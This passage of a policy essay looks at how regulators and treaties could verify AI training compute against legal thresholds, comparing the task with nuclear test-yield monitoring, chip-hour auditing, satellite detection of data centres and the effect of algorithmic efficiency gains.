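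Even the developer estimated the large model's utilisation from measurements on a small one. This hardly mattered here, because the hardware's maximum possible compute was less than a tenth of the EU threshold. Such a maximum is the most reliable evidence of compliance because it needs no assumption about utilisation, but it does not help with a run like the one with 50,000 chips.

Published error ranges do not establish how far to trust a compute estimate for a single model. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training models, assumes an error of plus or minus 30 percent in training compute and finds that this accounts for about 66 percent of the uncertainty in its results. Nesov's revision was far larger than 30 percent. The research group Epoch AI gives 80 percent ranges for how many models will exceed a threshold, allowing for uncertainty in chip prices, the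 length of training runs and how developers divide compute among models. These ranges help a regulator plan its workload, but they do not give the probability that a particular model exceeds the threshold.

### Calibration and measurement at the source

Full disclosure of even one training run would help outsiders considerably. If a company published the number of chips, how many days they ran and the total operations, anyone could calculate the run's utilisation and apply it to the company's other models. The two calibration tests in the 1974 protocol would have worked the same way.

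The correction would not last as long, however, because utilisation changes with the chips, the software and the kind of training, while the mantle under Kazakhstan stayed the same from one test to the next. In *Thomson*, utilisation was 85 percent for one large stage and 56 percent for another. Number formats change too. Nesov notes that Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while older chips ran twice as fast. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov also cut a forecast for the first training run of a larger 2027 model, again by a factor of four, from 6 × 10^27 operations to 1.5 × 10^27, although Kaplan had disclosed nothing about that model.

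Measuring compute where the chips are would avoid much of this guesswork. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that each AI company log the chip-hours and purpose of every computing job, and that an independent auditor check the published totals. They concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be much better than the factor of 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX. Like the factor of 1.3 in 1986, however, the 6 percent figure is a prediction about a method that nobody has yet used on an unwilling subject. The proposal would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable, so the auditor would also have to judge what each job was for.

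*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each meant to provide independent evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Using several layers protects well against random error and the failure of any one method. The same reasoning supports combining P waves with surface waves and Lg waves to estimate the yield of a nuclear test. In both cases, if several methods share an assumption and it is wrong, their results could all be wrong in the same direction.

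A power meter, for example, measures electricity, and converting that measurement into operations requires a model of how hard the chips were working. Baker and colleagues list estimating utilisation and power use among the problems that still need research. On-site equipment can therefore have a systematic error, as the hydrodynamic readings in alluvium did. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but those features face severe security problems, since a state may not trust the chips' supplier.

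A developer's secrets are an obstacle to on-site measurement, much as weapon designs were at the test sites, because an inspector who could see everything might learn how to copy the model. Baker and colleagues therefore concentrate on methods that check a developer's claims without exposing its models, data or code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a less formal plan by Anthropic to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. California may require some access of this kind. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that include independent testing and verification through all stages of training. Neither plan is specifically a method for counting operations.

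So far, the accuser's secrecy is somewhat less of a problem than it was in the 1980s. Nesov published the assumptions behind the compute estimates, and readers could see which ones changed. A government relying on its intelligence services would probably be less open. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty of checking such evidence as one disadvantage of using national intelligence.

California's legislators anticipated part of the problem. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model each year and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

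### Clustering under a limit

If training runs bunched just below 10^26, as Soviet yields did near 150 kilotons, that would suggest developers were adjusting their plans to California's law. Kaplan's figures show no such bunching, since many of the models were well below the line. But outside estimates could not reveal bunching if they are wrong by factors of two or four that vary by company.

Bunching just below the threshold would also mean something slightly different, because a developer can count operations during training and stop at 9.9 × 10^25, while a bomb designer cannot predict a yield exactly and has to aim low to be safe. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power it "has used, or intends to use", so California's law would cover a company that planned to cross the threshold even before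 it did. Intentions also mattered under the threshold treaty, because the two governments had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, but a seismometer could not show the intended yield.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a 150-kiloton explosion, a training run sends out no signal that distant stations can record, so a monitor may have to establish that it took place before estimating its size. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, 29 days for 10^25, and three days for 10^24, the strictest cap. A satellite would probably find the building that housed the 50,000 chips in the worked example, but it could not show what they were computing.

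Researchers can account for many of the chips in other ways. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, though it had located facilities holding only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI searched only for large facilities, and a government would have better sources. Still, apart from the chips attributed to China, 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. That is enough for 67 clusters of 50,000 chips, although most are presumably in ordinary commercial use.

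The verification proposals take their nuclear precedents mainly from parts of arms control other than test monitoring. Baker and colleagues mention the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the non-proliferation practice of treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. The closest category to test monitoring in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is geophysical sensing, which includes seismology, and only one of the eight proposals lists it. This is reasonable because chips make no seismic waves, but it means that the proposals draw little on the most relevant history of disputed estimates.

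The non-proliferation precedent could avoid some of those disputes. If an agreement made it a breach in itself to turn away inspectors or disconnect a sensor, a government could prove the breach without estimating the number of operations. The accusation would then rest on something the accused state had done, whereas the Reagan administration treated its own uncertainty as evidence against Moscow. Such a rule would not help against a hidden facility, and the cheating could be elaborate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers states that might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

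AI training also has no obvious counterpart to a single explosion. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and successful actions. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three Claude models with almost identical pretraining results that scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Limiting pretraining alone would leave developers free to put more compute into the later stage, just as limiting weapon tests alone would have left room for large "peaceful" explosions. California closes this gap by counting reinforcement learning and other later training along with the original run. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that Kaplan's figures also include reinforcement learning.

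Counting every stage does not settle all the cases. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made one of its Opus models partly in this way. The smaller model might be over the threshold if the larger model's training counts towards its total, and well under if it doesn't, so two people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about whether the model complies. For a similar reason, the diplomats who drafted the treaty on peaceful explosions had to write separate limits for single explosions and groups of explosions.

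A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, whereas better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 10^25 in 15 months and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. Even if compute were measured perfectly, a fixed limit would therefore allow more capable models over time. The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests convening experts regularly to revise the limits.

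For laws like California's, lowering the threshold would mainly add models to examine. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, even if it isn't changed. Lowering a treaty cap would make it harder to enforce. The 10,000 chips that satellites might miss could perform 2.8 × 10^24 operations in about eight days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspecting known facilities and tracking new chips would remain feasible as the cap fell, but finding hidden computing capacity would not.
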